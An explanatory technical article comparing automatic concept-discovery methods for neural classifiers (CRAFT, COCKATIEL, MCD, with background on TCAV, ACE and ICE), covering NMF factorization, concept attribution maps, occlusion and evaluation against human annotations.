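# Automatic concept discovery for neural classifiers: CRAFT, MCD and COCKATIEL compared on completeness and concept importance

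## What concept discovery does and where it came from

Concept discovery is a family of methods for explaining how a trained neural network sorts its inputs into classes. The methods collect the numbers that one of the network's internal layers produces for many inputs and look for patterns that recur in those numbers, so nobody has to list or label concepts beforehand. Each pattern is a candidate "concept", which for photographs might correspond to fur, a car tyre or the lettering on a door. A second calculation estimates how much each concept matters to the network's decisions.

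Three concept discovery methods appeared within about a year of each other. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) worked on image classifiers. *COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) applied the same technique to text. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery* (MCD; Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023) returned to images but defined a concept differently. All three work on activations inside the network.

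### The two halves of a classifier

Any neural classifier can be split into two functions run one after the other, an encoder and a head. The encoder turns an input into a list of numbers called activations. The head turns these into one raw score per class, called a logit, and a final softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Whoever is explaining the classifier chooses where to split it, usually near the output.

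ResNet-50, an image network that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced, gives concrete sizes. Its last convolutional block produces a 7 × 7 grid laid over the image, with 2,048 numbers at each of the 49 positions. Each of the 2,048 channels responds to some visual pattern that the network learned in training. Average pooling then takes the mean of every channel over the grid, which leaves a single activation vector a of 2,048 numbers. The head is one linear layer. It holds 2,048 weights for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, the photograph collection on which He and colleagues trained the network. With v for the weight vector of one class and b for a constant, the bias, the logit of that class is

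z = v·a + b

where v·a means: multiply each activation by its weight and add up the products.

The block ends in a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so its activations are never negative. CRAFT and COCKATIEL need non-negative activations. MCD instead needs the linear head, because splitting a into parts also splits v·a into parts that add up exactly to v·a.

### Why a heatmap was not enough

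The usual explanation for an image classifier is an attribution heatmap, which colours each region of the picture by its influence on the score. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, obtained one almost for free from the formula above. Pooling is an average over positions, so the order of the two sums can change:

z − b = (1/49) Σ v·a(x,y)

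where a(x,y) is the activation vector at one grid position and the sum runs over all 49. Each term is that position's share of the logit. Stretch the grid of terms over the photograph and the regions that raised the score light up.

At each position, v·a(x,y) sums 2,048 products into one number. Two regions can therefore be equally bright because of entirely different channels, and a reader can't tell this from the map. Other heatmap techniques use gradients or hide parts of the image, but they also produce only one number per location.

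Fel and colleagues open the CRAFT paper with an example of this problem. A ResNet-50 classifies a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". A heatmap from RISE, a method that masks random parts of an image and records how the score changes, shows which pixels were influential but doesn't explain the mistake. CRAFT separates and locates two concepts in the same photograph: "dirt", which often appears in pictures of shovels, and "ski pants", which people tend to wear while clearing snow from a driveway. On this reading, the network mistook the legs of the spacesuit for winter clothing, which it associated with shovels. It probably made this mistake because its training images contained no astronaut's trousers.

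Some of this explanation comes from the researchers, since CRAFT returns only image crops, scores and locations. People supplied the words "dirt" and "ski pants" after looking at the crops, and the remark about the training images is a conjecture. Fel and colleagues concede in their appendix that some concepts are hard to label and that this can invite confirmation bias. Still, the output narrows the guessing considerably, because an engineer who suspects "ski pants" can check the shovel photographs.

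*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim et al., 2017) points out that a heatmap describes a single picture, so a person who wants to know whether ears matter to the class "cat" must inspect many heatmaps. It also cites work in which networks with randomized weights produced heatmaps similar to those of trained networks. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis by CRAFT's first author, reports that in user tests, heatmaps were enough to spot biases in simple settings but were ineffective in complex ones. Fel offers two possible reasons. One is that the models reason too differently from people, which would have to be fixed in training. The other, which concept discovery assumes, is that heatmaps show where the important evidence is but not what it is.

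### From concepts people supply to concepts a method finds

Kim and colleagues started this line of work with TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which tests a concept the user already has in mind rather than discovering one. To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", the user gathers photographs of striped things (thirty were enough in some of the experiments) and a set of random photographs, and runs both through the encoder. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The direction c, perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, points from "no stripes" towards "stripes".

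TCAV then takes each zebra photograph and computes a directional derivative, the rate at which the zebra logit rises when the activations move slightly along c:

S = ∇z(a)·c

The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. Even a meaningless set of images yields a direction c. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with new random photographs each time, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

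The score counts signs and ignores sizes, so it is coarse at the layer the later methods favour. If the head is linear, the gradient of z is v everywhere, so S equals v·c for every image and the score can only be 0 or 1. A concept that barely helps the class and one that dominates it would both get a 1. Kim and colleagues note that the magnitudes could be used instead. Earlier layers give a more graded score, but Fel and colleagues object that gradients in neural networks are noisy and that the noise grows with the distance between the layer and the output.

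A simpler objection to TCAV, that someone has to think of each concept before testing it, led to a successor. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, note that the range of possible concepts is unlimited and sometimes unclear, that each concept needs hand-labelled examples, and that people may pick the wrong ones. In their results, the most important concept for the class "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball, and 48 of the 50 training images they checked contained a jersey. An analyst using TCAV would have found this only by already suspecting that jerseys mattered.

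Their method, ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), replaces the user's examples with pieces of the class's own images:

1. Take 50 images of one class and cut each into 15, then 50, then 80 segments, so that the pieces range from whole objects down to patches of texture.
2. Resize every segment to the network's input size, fill the empty area with grey, and record its activations.
3. Sort the segments into 25 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups points around centres.
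4. Keep the 40 segments nearest each centre, and drop clusters that have few members or come from only one or a few images.
5. Treat each surviving cluster as a concept and compute its TCAV score.

Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on 100 ImageNet classes and reported its limitations. In one case, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three separate concepts with similarly high scores, and they could not tell whether the network represents the three separately or the clustering had split one concept.

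Later work found other faults in ACE. Fel and colleagues observe that a segment can belong to only one cluster and that the grey filling may itself influence the activations. Vielhaben and colleagues add that the segmentation ignores the model, so the segments need not correspond to anything the network represents, and that resizing them distorts shapes and removes information about scale. The criticism with the most lasting influence came from *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020). Because ACE discards some segments and reduces the rest to cluster membership, there is no good way to get from the concepts back to a prediction, and hence no way to measure how much of the prediction the concepts capture.

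Zhang and colleagues' alternative, ICE, drops segments altogether. It takes the activation vector at every grid position of every image and stacks them as the rows of a matrix A, so that n images on a 7 × 7 grid give 49n rows. It then factorizes the matrix:

A ≈ UWᵀ

The columns of W are concept directions, together the concept bank. Each row of U holds the coefficients, which say how much of each concept is present at that position. Whatever the product fails to reproduce is the residual, R = A − UWᵀ. Multiplying U and W back together gives approximate activations, and the head can turn those into a prediction to set beside the original one. With average pooling and a linear head the logit becomes

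z = Σ ūₖ(v·wₖ) + v·r̄ + b

where ūₖ is the average coefficient of concept k in the image, wₖ its direction and r̄ the average residual. The weight v·wₖ is TCAV's directional derivative again, this time with its size kept, and it is the same for every image. The residual now has a visible term of its own.

Zhang and colleagues tried three factorization methods. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variation, reproduced the network's predictions best. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which allows no negative numbers in U or W, did almost as well, and k-means did worst. The researchers still preferred NMF because people in their experiments found its concepts easier to understand.

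Fel and colleagues, who introduced CRAFT, say ICE's major drawback is that its concepts are tied to location, so grass at the top of an image would count as a different concept from grass at the bottom. This seems inconsistent with ICE's procedure, which makes each position a separate row without recording where it came from, so two patches of grass with the same activations get the same coefficients. The criticism would fit TCAV better, because Kim and colleagues flatten the whole grid into one long vector in which every position has its own coordinates. ICE does differ from CRAFT in factorizing before pooling rather than after it. Two other objections to ICE are better supported. Like ACE, it makes the user fix a layer in advance, which Fel and colleagues criticize because different concepts can merge at a given layer. It also allows each concept only a single direction, a restriction that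 Vielhaben and colleagues set out to remove.

### Two steps, and where the three methods part

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that ACE, ICE and CRAFT all first extract concepts from the activations and then estimate their importance. The extraction step approximates the activations A as UWᵀ, under a constraint that differs between methods. With k-means, each row of U selects exactly one concept. PCA requires perpendicular directions, and NMF requires non-negative numbers throughout. Sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rebuild activations from a few active coefficients, fit the same description. The two steps are separable, so one can keep a set of concepts and change the scoring rule. A misleading explanation may therefore come from badly chosen concepts or from bad scores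 for good ones, and a test of the final ranking alone may not distinguish the two.

Readers who go on to the papers should watch the letters, which change meaning from one to the next.

| Quantity | CRAFT | COCKATIEL | MCD | ICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | g | h | h | E |
| Head | h | c | g | C |
| Activations (A, or a for one input) | A | A | φ | A, flattened to V |
| Concept directions (W) | W | W | basis vectors c | P |
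| Coefficients (U) | U | U | components of φ | S |
| Class weight vector (v) | no letter | no letter | w | W |

The symbols most likely to confuse readers are h, which is the head in CRAFT and the encoder in both later papers, and U, which stands for the residual in ICE.

CRAFT and COCKATIEL define a concept as one direction, present in some non-negative amount, while MCD defines it as a subspace, meaning every combination of several directions, so a concept can vary internally. The methods also differ in whether the discovered set is complete. CRAFT and COCKATIEL make the residual small but do not guarantee that it is unimportant, while MCD keeps it as an extra component and so accounts for the whole logit apart from the bias. This partly explains why they measure importance differently. MCD's components add up, so it can compute each concept's contribution directly from the linear head.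 CRAFT and COCKATIEL scale the coefficients down at random and measure how much of the resulting variation in the output involves each concept, which is called the total Sobol index.

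## CRAFT: image concepts as non-negative parts

CRAFT explains an image classifier one class at a time. Like ICE, it factorizes activations with NMF, but the rows of its matrix come from random crops of the images rather than single grid positions. Fel and colleagues also added a way to split a broad concept into narrower ones, heatmaps that show where a concept appears in an image, and a new importance score, the total Sobol index.

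### From photographs to activations

CRAFT starts with images that the network assigns to the class, whatever their labels. The set for "shovel" can therefore include the astronaut on the Moon, and it excludes real shovels that the network classified as something else. Fel and colleagues chose predictions over labels because they want to explain the model rather than the people who labelled the data. They warn that keeping only correctly classified images may hide important biases and failures.

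Under this rule, images that the network wrongly classifies as "shovel" contribute crops to the factorization but shovels it misses don't, so an analyst who wants to know why the network missed one has to examine the class it predicted instead. Users have to apply the rule themselves, because the code that Fel and colleagues released works on whatever images it is given. Its instructions recommend at least 500 images from the class.

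CRAFT then takes random crops of these images and resizes each one to the network's input size. Rectangular crops don't need the grey filling that ACE put around its segments, because they contain only pixels from the photograph. Fel and colleagues add that networks should be able to handle crops because they are now routinely trained on them.

Xplique, an explanation library that includes CRAFT, uses crops 64 pixels wide by default, according to the documentation from Fel and colleagues. On a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks, a square crop of that width covers about 8% of the area, and resizing magnifies it 3.5 times. Because all crops are the same size, they keep their scale relative to one another, unlike ACE's segments, but the network may still respond differently to the magnified contents.

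The encoder and average pooling turn each crop into one activation vector. Pooling discards position within the crop. The vectors form the rows of the matrix A, which has one column per channel.

### The factorization, with numbers

CRAFT looks for two matrices without negative entries, the coefficients U and the concept bank W, whose product comes as close as possible to A:

minimize ½‖A − UWᵀ‖² subject to U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0

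The squared norm is the sum of the squared entries of the residual. The user fixes the number of concepts, r, in advance. Fel and colleagues used 25 in all their experiments, while the example in their released code uses 10 and Xplique's default is 20. With 25 concepts, 1,000 crops and 2,048 channels, U and W use about 76,000 numbers to approximate the two million in A, which works only if the same patterns recur.

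In a made-up example, the class is "chain saw" and there are four crops, three channels and two concepts. People who look at the crops would name the concepts "blade" and "tree trunk".

| Crop | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Blade coefficient | Trunk coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

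The three channel columns form A and the last two columns form U. The concept directions are w₁ = (1, 1, 0) for the blade and w₂ = (0, 1, 1) for the trunk. Crop 3 is one blade plus two trunks:

1 × (1, 1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, 1) = (1, 3, 2)

Channel 2 responds to both objects, so no single channel separates them cleanly, but the two directions do. In this example, the product UWᵀ reproduces A exactly, but real activations always leave a residual.

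To find U and W, a solver alternates between finding the best U with W fixed and finding the best W with U fixed. Each step is a non-negative least squares problem, which means approximating a target by a weighted sum with no negative weights so as to minimize the squared error. This problem is convex, so any minimum the solver reaches is the best one for that step. Optimizing both matrices together is not convex, so the solver may settle on a solution that small changes cannot improve, even though a quite different pair of matrices would fit better.

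Once the bank exists, CRAFT can describe any new image, including a whole photograph, without repeating the factorization. It keeps W and solves one small problem for the image's activation vector a:

minimize ½‖a − uWᵀ‖² subject to u ≥ 0

For a = (2, 3, 1), the solution u = (2, 1) is an exact fit, with two blades and one trunk. The vector a = (3, 0, 0) is harder to fit because both concepts use channel 2, which this image doesn't activate. Ordinary least squares gives (2, −1), with a squared error of 3. The non-negativity constraint changes the best solution to (1.5, 0) and raises the error to 4.5, but it avoids a trunk coefficient of −1, which would be difficult to interpret. Zhang and colleagues had accepted the same trade-off when they preferred NMF to PCA.

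### Why insist on non-negative parts?

Fel and colleagues argue mainly that non-negative parts can only add up. If a concept is present in a crop, its full contribution appears in the reconstructed activations because no other concept can subtract from it. An analyst can then read an image as a sum of parts, such as some amount of blade plus some amount of trunk. In PCA, by contrast, a large positive amount of one component may mainly offset a large negative amount of another.

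They also argue that the constraint encourages sparsity, or many zeros in both matrices. Crop 1 in the table shows why. It contains the blade, but its third channel is zero, so in an exact factorization the blade's direction can't include channel 3, because no other concept could cancel the positive value it would add. Activations after a ReLU contain many zeros, and each one rules out pairing that crop with a concept that uses that channel. Zeros in W reduce the overlap between concepts, and zeros in U reduce the number of concepts needed to describe each image.

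Hoyer (2004), in *Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints*, observed that NMF does not always produce parts, and obtained better decompositions by adding a sparseness constraint. Fel and colleagues used the plain objective and mention sparsity constraints only as a promising direction for later work. Pooling probably weakens the mechanism too, because a channel's average over 49 positions is zero only if the channel is zero at all 49.

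The argument about crops with mixed content is stronger. ACE's clustering would have assigned crop 3 to either the blade or the trunk, whereas NMF assigns it partly to each. CRAFT needs this because its random rectangular crops ignore object outlines and often include parts of both the saw and the tree.

For the class "chain saw", Fel and colleagues describe six concepts that they found in a ResNet-50V2: the engine, the blade, and four that are not part of a chain saw (a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk). The most important concepts for "church" looked like vaults, crosses and stained glass. Those for "English springer", a breed of dog, looked like eyes, noses and fluffy ears.

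The researchers illustrated each concept with the crops that had the highest coefficients and with synthetic images made by feature visualization, which adjusts an image until its activations are large and point along the concept's direction wₖ. They judged that the synthetic images matched the crops. The paper shows only a handful of well-chosen classes, which is weak evidence about the others, but readers can look those up in an interactive demonstration that Fel later built, which covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes of a ResNet.

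### Splitting a concept at an earlier layer

Some concepts remain unclear even in the image crops that activate them most. Fel and colleagues attribute this to the depth of the layer. The final layer can only separate classes linearly, so training pulls each class's activations together in later layers, and patterns that were distinct in earlier layers merge. A factorization near the output may then return a single direction for several of these patterns.

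Their remedy is to go back to where the patterns were still apart:

1. Factorize the crops at a late layer and choose a concept that is hard to understand.
2. Find the 90th percentile of that concept's coefficients and keep only the crops above it, the 10% that express the concept most strongly.
3. Run these crops through a shorter encoder, which stops at an earlier layer, and factorize the new activations.

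The concepts from step 3 are sub-concepts of the one chosen in step 1. In the paper's "parachute" example, the researchers split a concept from the first factorization into sub-concepts to build a small hierarchy for the class. They point out that ACE and ICE already perform one such step without naming it. The network groups the images of a class at its output, and both methods split that group at the layer before.

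Recursion lets the user follow a poor first choice of layer with a better one, but a person still decides which concepts are unclear and how far back to go. The 10% rule is also the same for every concept, however common. If jeans appear in only 3% of the crops, most of the selected crops will contain hardly any denim.

The data also shrink quickly. A thousand crops leave a hundred for the first split and ten for the next, which is too few to support 25 concepts. An analyst who wants a deep hierarchy has to start with many images or take new crops from the selected images.

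### Locating a concept in a picture

The coefficients give the amount of a concept in an image but not its position. Fel and colleagues wanted a heatmap for each concept, which they call a concept attribution map. Many heatmap techniques rely on gradients, that is, on how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Here the output of interest is a concept's coefficient uₖ, not a class score. By the chain rule its gradient has two factors:

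∂u/∂x = (∂u/∂a)(∂a/∂x)

where x stands for the pixels. The second factor is routine, since deep learning software computes it by working backwards through the encoder. The first is difficult because u has no formula. It is whatever a solver returns after many rounds of improvement.

The pseudo-inverse of Wᵀ is a matrix that turns activations directly into coefficients, so its gradient is easy to obtain, but it solves the ordinary least squares problem and ignores the condition that no coefficient may be negative. Fel and colleagues make this point through the singular value decomposition, which is the standard tool for computing a pseudo-inverse and also solves the factorization problem without its constraints.

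For the image with activations (3, 0, 0), the pseudo-inverse gives the trunk a coefficient of −1 and a gradient of (−1/3, 1/3, 2/3), which implies that slightly more activity in channel 3 would raise the coefficient. In the constrained solution the coefficient is zero and stays zero after any small change in the activations, so its true gradient is zero. A map based on the pseudo-inverse would therefore highlight regions for a concept that CRAFT doesn't find in the picture. The two approaches agree for an image such as (2, 3, 1), where both coefficients are positive, but with 25 concepts and a photograph that contains only a few of them, many coefficients ought to be zero.

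The researchers' solution starts from the equations that any constrained optimum must satisfy, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. For one image and a fixed bank they are:

(uWᵀ − a)W − μ = 0

uₖμₖ = 0 for every concept k

u ≥ 0 and μ ≥ 0

The vector μ holds one dual variable per concept, which measures how strongly the constraint keeps that concept's coefficient from falling below zero. For (3, 0, 0), the solution is u = (1.5, 0) and μ = (0, 1.5). The blade's coefficient is positive, so its constraint has no effect and its dual variable is 0. The trunk's coefficient would be negative without the constraint, so it is held at zero and its dual variable is 1.5. The second condition requires the coefficient, the dual variable or both to be zero for every concept.

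Now collect the equalities into one function, F(u, μ, a) = 0. If the activations change slightly, u and μ have to change in step so that F stays at zero. The implicit function theorem turns this requirement into a gradient:

∂(u, μ)/∂a = −(∂F/∂(u, μ))⁻¹ (∂F/∂a)

In the example, the formula correctly gives the blade a gradient of (1/2, 1/2, 0) and the trunk a gradient of zero. It requires the matrix in the first bracket to have an inverse. This condition fails when a concept is about to appear, with its coefficient and dual variable both at zero, because the gradient then depends on the direction of the change.

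The calculation depends only on the solution, not on the steps that led to it, so the software doesn't have to store and retrace those steps. It does need the dual variables, which aren't returned by the NMF routine in scikit-learn, a popular Python library. Fel and colleagues therefore wrote their own solver, based on the alternating direction method of multipliers. This method keeps two copies of each matrix, one that fits the data and one that satisfies the constraints, and uses dual variables to make the copies agree. The researchers start the solver from scikit-learn's answer to save time. Finding the inverse would require too much computation, so they solve the corresponding system of equations step by step instead.

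Given ∂u/∂a, any gradient-based heatmap technique can target a concept instead of a class. The maps for "chain saw" use Grad-CAM, which weights the channels of a layer by their gradients. This takes a moderate amount of computation, one backward pass per concept.

Concepts can also be mapped without gradients. Techniques that mask parts of the image, such as RISE, only have to solve the non-negative least squares problem again for each masked version. The Xplique documentation from Fel and colleagues strongly recommends splitting the network just before global average pooling, where the 7 × 7 grid is still intact. This allows an even simpler method, which is to solve for the coefficients at each of the 49 positions. The result is a coarse map of every concept, much as ICE had already produced.

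### Conceded limits and a test with random weights

Solving NMF exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Fel and colleagues accept an approximation and acknowledge that it may not be unique. Some differences between solutions are harmless. For example, doubling a concept's direction and halving its coefficients leaves the reconstruction unchanged. But the concepts themselves can also differ. Suppose that only crops 3 and 4 from the table were available. Blade and trunk would reproduce them perfectly, but so would using the crops themselves, (1, 3, 2) and (3, 4, 1), as the two concepts. This alternative fails when crops 1 and 2 are included, because each shows one object alone and no non-negative mixture of crops 3 and 4 can produce it.

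The example also suggests why the number and size of crops matter. A small crop is more likely to show only one concept, and a large set is more likely to include such a crop for every concept. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that CRAFT may give poor explanations when there are too few images of the class.

The CRAFT paper describes the low variance between runs as somewhat reassuring. This variance comes from its deletion and insertion tests, which were repeated with five random seeds on 100,000 images. Similar curves show that the runs found concepts with similar overall influence on the output, but not that they found the same concepts.

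Another limit is that the NMF objective includes only the activations, not the head. It therefore penalizes an error of a given size equally in every channel, whether the head gives that channel a large weight for this class or none. *FACE* (2025) tries to address this limit and claims that its concepts match the model's reasoning more faithfully than those of CRAFT and ICE.

Fel and colleagues also applied a check that researchers had earlier used on heatmaps. If an explanation looks the same for a trained network and for one with random weights, it can't reflect anything the network learned. They gave a ResNet-50V2 random weights, ran the extraction again and looked at the three most relevant concepts for "chain saw". The concepts no longer showed engines and blades, and the crops were grouped mainly by colour.

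CRAFT passes the check in that its output depends on the trained weights, though the researchers showed only one class and judged the difference by eye. The check is also easy to pass, since it compares a trained network with an untrained one, and it could not detect a bank that mixes real concepts badly. The colour groups show that NMF returns visually consistent crops even from an untrained network, so consistency alone does not indicate that a concept matters to a prediction.

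### Layers with negative activations

All of this assumes non-negative activations, which many current networks don't produce. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models and many newer image classifiers, often use the GELU activation function, which resembles ReLU but lets small negative values through. Other transformer layers output negative values without this limit. A product of two non-negative matrices can't reproduce any of these negative values.

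The strictest response is to avoid layers with negative activations. Xplique's documentation for CRAFT says that activations must be positive and suggests using a layer after a ReLU or a similar function. *Non-Negative Matrix Factorization (NMF)*, from the Kempner Institute at Harvard, likewise defines the basic method in the institute's Overcomplete library for a non-negative matrix.

Other libraries replace negative values with zero. Ecco, a toolkit for examining language models, does this before every factorization because GELU produces small negative values, according to a comment in its code. *Interpreto* (2025) presents an open-source library for explaining language models. The library's documentation page, *Optimization-based Dictionary Learning*, lists an option that forces activations to be positive, which is off by default.

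The effect of clipping negative activations to zero depends on the layer. GELU never outputs less than about −0.17, so clipping changes each value only slightly. In a layer whose values are spread evenly around zero, clipping sets about half of them to zero, and the concepts then describe activations quite different from those the head receives.

A third approach, convex NMF, relaxes the constraint. The Kempner Institute's *Convex Non-Negative Matrix Factorization (Convex NMF)* explains that this method keeps the coefficients non-negative and builds each concept as a non-negative combination of rows of A. A concept can then contain negative numbers if the data do, and an analyst can still read its coefficient as an amount.

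Semi-NMF requires only one of the two matrices to be non-negative, and sources disagree about which. Le Roux, de Cheveigné and Parra, who used it to find recurring events in signals, let the patterns take any sign and kept their amounts non-negative. The Kempner Institute's *Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization (Semi-NMF)* describes the reverse, with non-negative concepts and coefficients of either sign. That version allows negative amounts of a concept, such as "minus one tree trunk", which CRAFT's constraint was meant to exclude.

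The technique remains in use. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) applies semi-NMF to the fully connected layers of language models and reports good results against existing unsupervised methods and a strong supervised baseline. Interpreto also offers the technique, but uses Overcomplete's implementation, so users should check the signs of the coefficients before reading them as amounts.

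## COCKATIEL: the same factorization applied to text classifiers

COCKATIEL keeps most of CRAFT's procedure. It gathers pieces of the inputs that a classifier assigns to one class, factorizes their activations with NMF and ranks the resulting concepts by total Sobol index. To adapt the procedure from photographs to text, Jourdan and colleagues had to decide how to divide text into pieces, which layer's activations to factorize in a language model, and how to find the words that express each concept.

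### Excerpts instead of crops

Jourdan and colleagues cut texts at linguistic boundaries because a random run of words may mean nothing, whereas a random crop of a photograph usually still shows something. They let an analyst keep each text whole, split it into sentences of at least six words, or split it into clauses. They advise against excerpts of only one or two words, whose meaning is usually too unfocused to explain anything.

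Whole texts suit an analyst who wants to capture the general mood of a review. Sentences give simpler concepts because a sentence tends to make a single point. The six-word minimum exists because one dataset, of beer reviews, has many very short sentences, which convey too little on their own.

The class filter applies to the whole text, so if the model classifies a review as positive, every sentence in it goes into the factorization for "positive". A favourable film review may still complain about the soundtrack, and such complaints can form a separate concept. A concept found for a class is therefore not necessarily a reason the model predicts that class.

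The encoder also receives each sentence alone, although the classifier was trained on whole reviews. For example, "I expected to hate it" is a good sign at the start of a rave review but ambiguous by itself. CRAFT's magnified crops raise a similar concern.

### One vector, taken after the attention layers

Most of the experiments use RoBERTa, a transformer trained on books, Wikipedia, news and web pages. Its stacked attention layers update the representation of each word using those of the other words. A single vector representing the whole text then enters a small classification head with one hidden layer. COCKATIEL takes its activations from that hidden layer, so each excerpt gives one row of the matrix A.

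Other researchers had tried to explain models by reading their attention weights. Jourdan and colleagues cite work that casts doubt on this, because people can train a model to have misleading attention maps and because different weights can produce the same output. COCKATIEL avoids both problems because the analyst only has to run the encoder, not interpret the attention weights inside it. The drawback is that the concepts describe what the attention layers produced but not how they produced it.

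COCKATIEL also does not include CRAFT's recursion, which splits an unclear concept at an earlier layer. RoBERTa's earlier layers lie inside the transformer, where activations can be negative, so an analyst could not apply NMF there without further changes.

### Masking words to find what a concept responds to

CRAFT can locate a concept in an image with gradients. COCKATIEL uses occlusion, which removes one element of the text at a time and measures the effect on the concept's coefficient. For concept k and element j of a sentence x, the influence is

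φ(k, j) = uₖ(x) − uₖ(x without j)

The element can be a word or a clause. The bank W stays fixed, and only the coefficients change.

The example below uses an invented sentence, "Lovely dark colour but a bitter finish", and invented activations with three channels. The two concepts are "appearance", with direction (1, 1, 0), and "taste", with direction (0, 1, 1).

| Word removed | Activations | Appearance coefficient | Taste coefficient | Influence on appearance | Influence on taste |
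|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (3, 4, 1) | 3 | 1 | – | – |
| dark | (2, 3, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| colour | (1, 2, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| but | (4, 5, 1) | 4 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| bitter | (3, 3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Removing "colour" lowers the appearance coefficient from 3 to 1, so the word's influence is 2. Influence can be negative, although the coefficients never are. Removing "but", for example, raises the appearance coefficient, so its influence on that concept is negative. The paper's illustrations colour each word by the concept it influences most, with darker shades for stronger influence.

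The table fits both concepts together, as CRAFT does for a new image. Jourdan and colleagues' published formula fits each concept separately, which gives different results when directions overlap. Here both concepts use channel 2, so the taste concept, fitted alone, would start at 2.5 and fall to 1.5 without "colour", and the word would appear to influence taste as well.

Jourdan and colleagues chose occlusion partly because it had been more faithful than several gradient methods in an earlier comparison on LSTM and BERT text models. It also takes little compute, since a 20-word sentence needs only 21 runs of the encoder, and it doesn't require gradients through the attention layers. However, occlusion can underrate redundant words. If a review uses both "dull" and "boring", removing either one may change little, so both look unimportant.

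COCKATIEL replaces the removed token with a zero. If that zero is a token ID, it is RoBERTa's start-of-text marker, so some of the measured change may come from the unusual input rather than the missing word.

### A ReLU that needs training

In their abstract, Jourdan and colleagues call COCKATIEL post-hoc, meaning it explains a model after training, and model-agnostic, meaning it does not depend on the architecture. They add that it does not reduce the model's accuracy or require a new model. In the body of the paper, they state that the network must have a layer with no negative activations.

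RoBERTa's usual classification head doesn't satisfy this condition, because it applies tanh to the hidden layer, and tanh can return negative values. Jourdan and colleagues added a ReLU after the head's first layer and fine-tuned the models on each dataset. They built the paper's other network themselves, an LSTM (an older design that reads a text word by word) that also has a ReLU just before its final layer. The experiments therefore don't show that the method works on a classifier that someone else had finished.

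If a company already uses a RoBERTa classifier with the ordinary head, adding a ReLU would change its logits. For example, a channel with an activation of −0.8 and a class weight of −2 adds 1.6 to the logit, but a ReLU would set the activation to zero and remove that contribution. Since this happens in many channels at once, the company would have to fine-tune the model again, producing a second model that makes its own mistakes. COCKATIEL would explain the second model, so anyone investigating decisions the first had already made would need to check that the two agree, above all on the disputed cases. Jourdan and colleagues report no accuracy for the same RoBERTa without the ReLU, so the effect of adding it on accuracy is unknown.

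"Post-hoc" is accurate for networks that already have a layer with non-negative activations. For other networks, non-negativity is closer to a design requirement, and later work by some of the same researchers treats it as one. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of concept explanations, fine-tuned two transformers to have positive activations so that NMF could run, and counted the modified versions as separate models. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) used ready-made classifiers from Hugging Face and replaced NMF with semi-NMF because the activations could be negative. This leaves the classifier unchanged but relaxes the non-negativity constraint.

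After the added ReLU, only one linear layer remains, so the class logit splits into concept terms and a residual term, as in ICE. Each concept affects the logit through one fixed number, v·wₖ, and concepts cannot interact until the softmax. This makes the final step easy to explain, but nearly all of RoBERTa's computation happens before it. The final layer distinguishes a "boring film" concept from a "worst film" concept only by the size of this number, so people may see a distinction in the excerpts that does not affect the decision.

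### Do the concepts match what people annotate?

Jourdan and colleagues tested the concepts on beer reviews in which users rate several aspects of each beer. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict only whether the overall rating was above 3. In 994 of the reviews, annotators had marked which sentences discuss each aspect, and the researchers checked whether any concept picked out the sentences on appearance, aroma, palate or taste.

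The closest competitor was ConRAT, which Antognini and Faltings (2021) also trained on the overall rating alone in *Rationalization through Concepts*. ConRAT is a classifier that selects ten chunks of consecutive words, one per concept, and predicts the rating from those chunks, which serve as its explanation. For this test, its developers kept the five concepts that overlapped least.

The table gives averages over the four aspects, in percent. Precision is the share of the selected text that annotators marked, recall is the share of the marked text that the method selected, and F1 combines the two.

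| | COCKATIEL, l = 20 | ConRAT, l = 20 | COCKATIEL, l = 10 | ConRAT, l = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 40.6 | 43.8 | 39.5 | 38.2 |
| Recall | 58.4 | 39.7 | 58.4 | 17.6 |
| F1 | 47.0 | 40.9 | 45.5 | 23.8 |

Antognini and Faltings use l for the length of each chunk in words, while Jourdan and colleagues use it for the number of concepts. Jourdan and colleagues still list both methods under the same headings, and their ConRAT scores for each aspect are those Antognini and Faltings published for chunks of 20 and 10 words.

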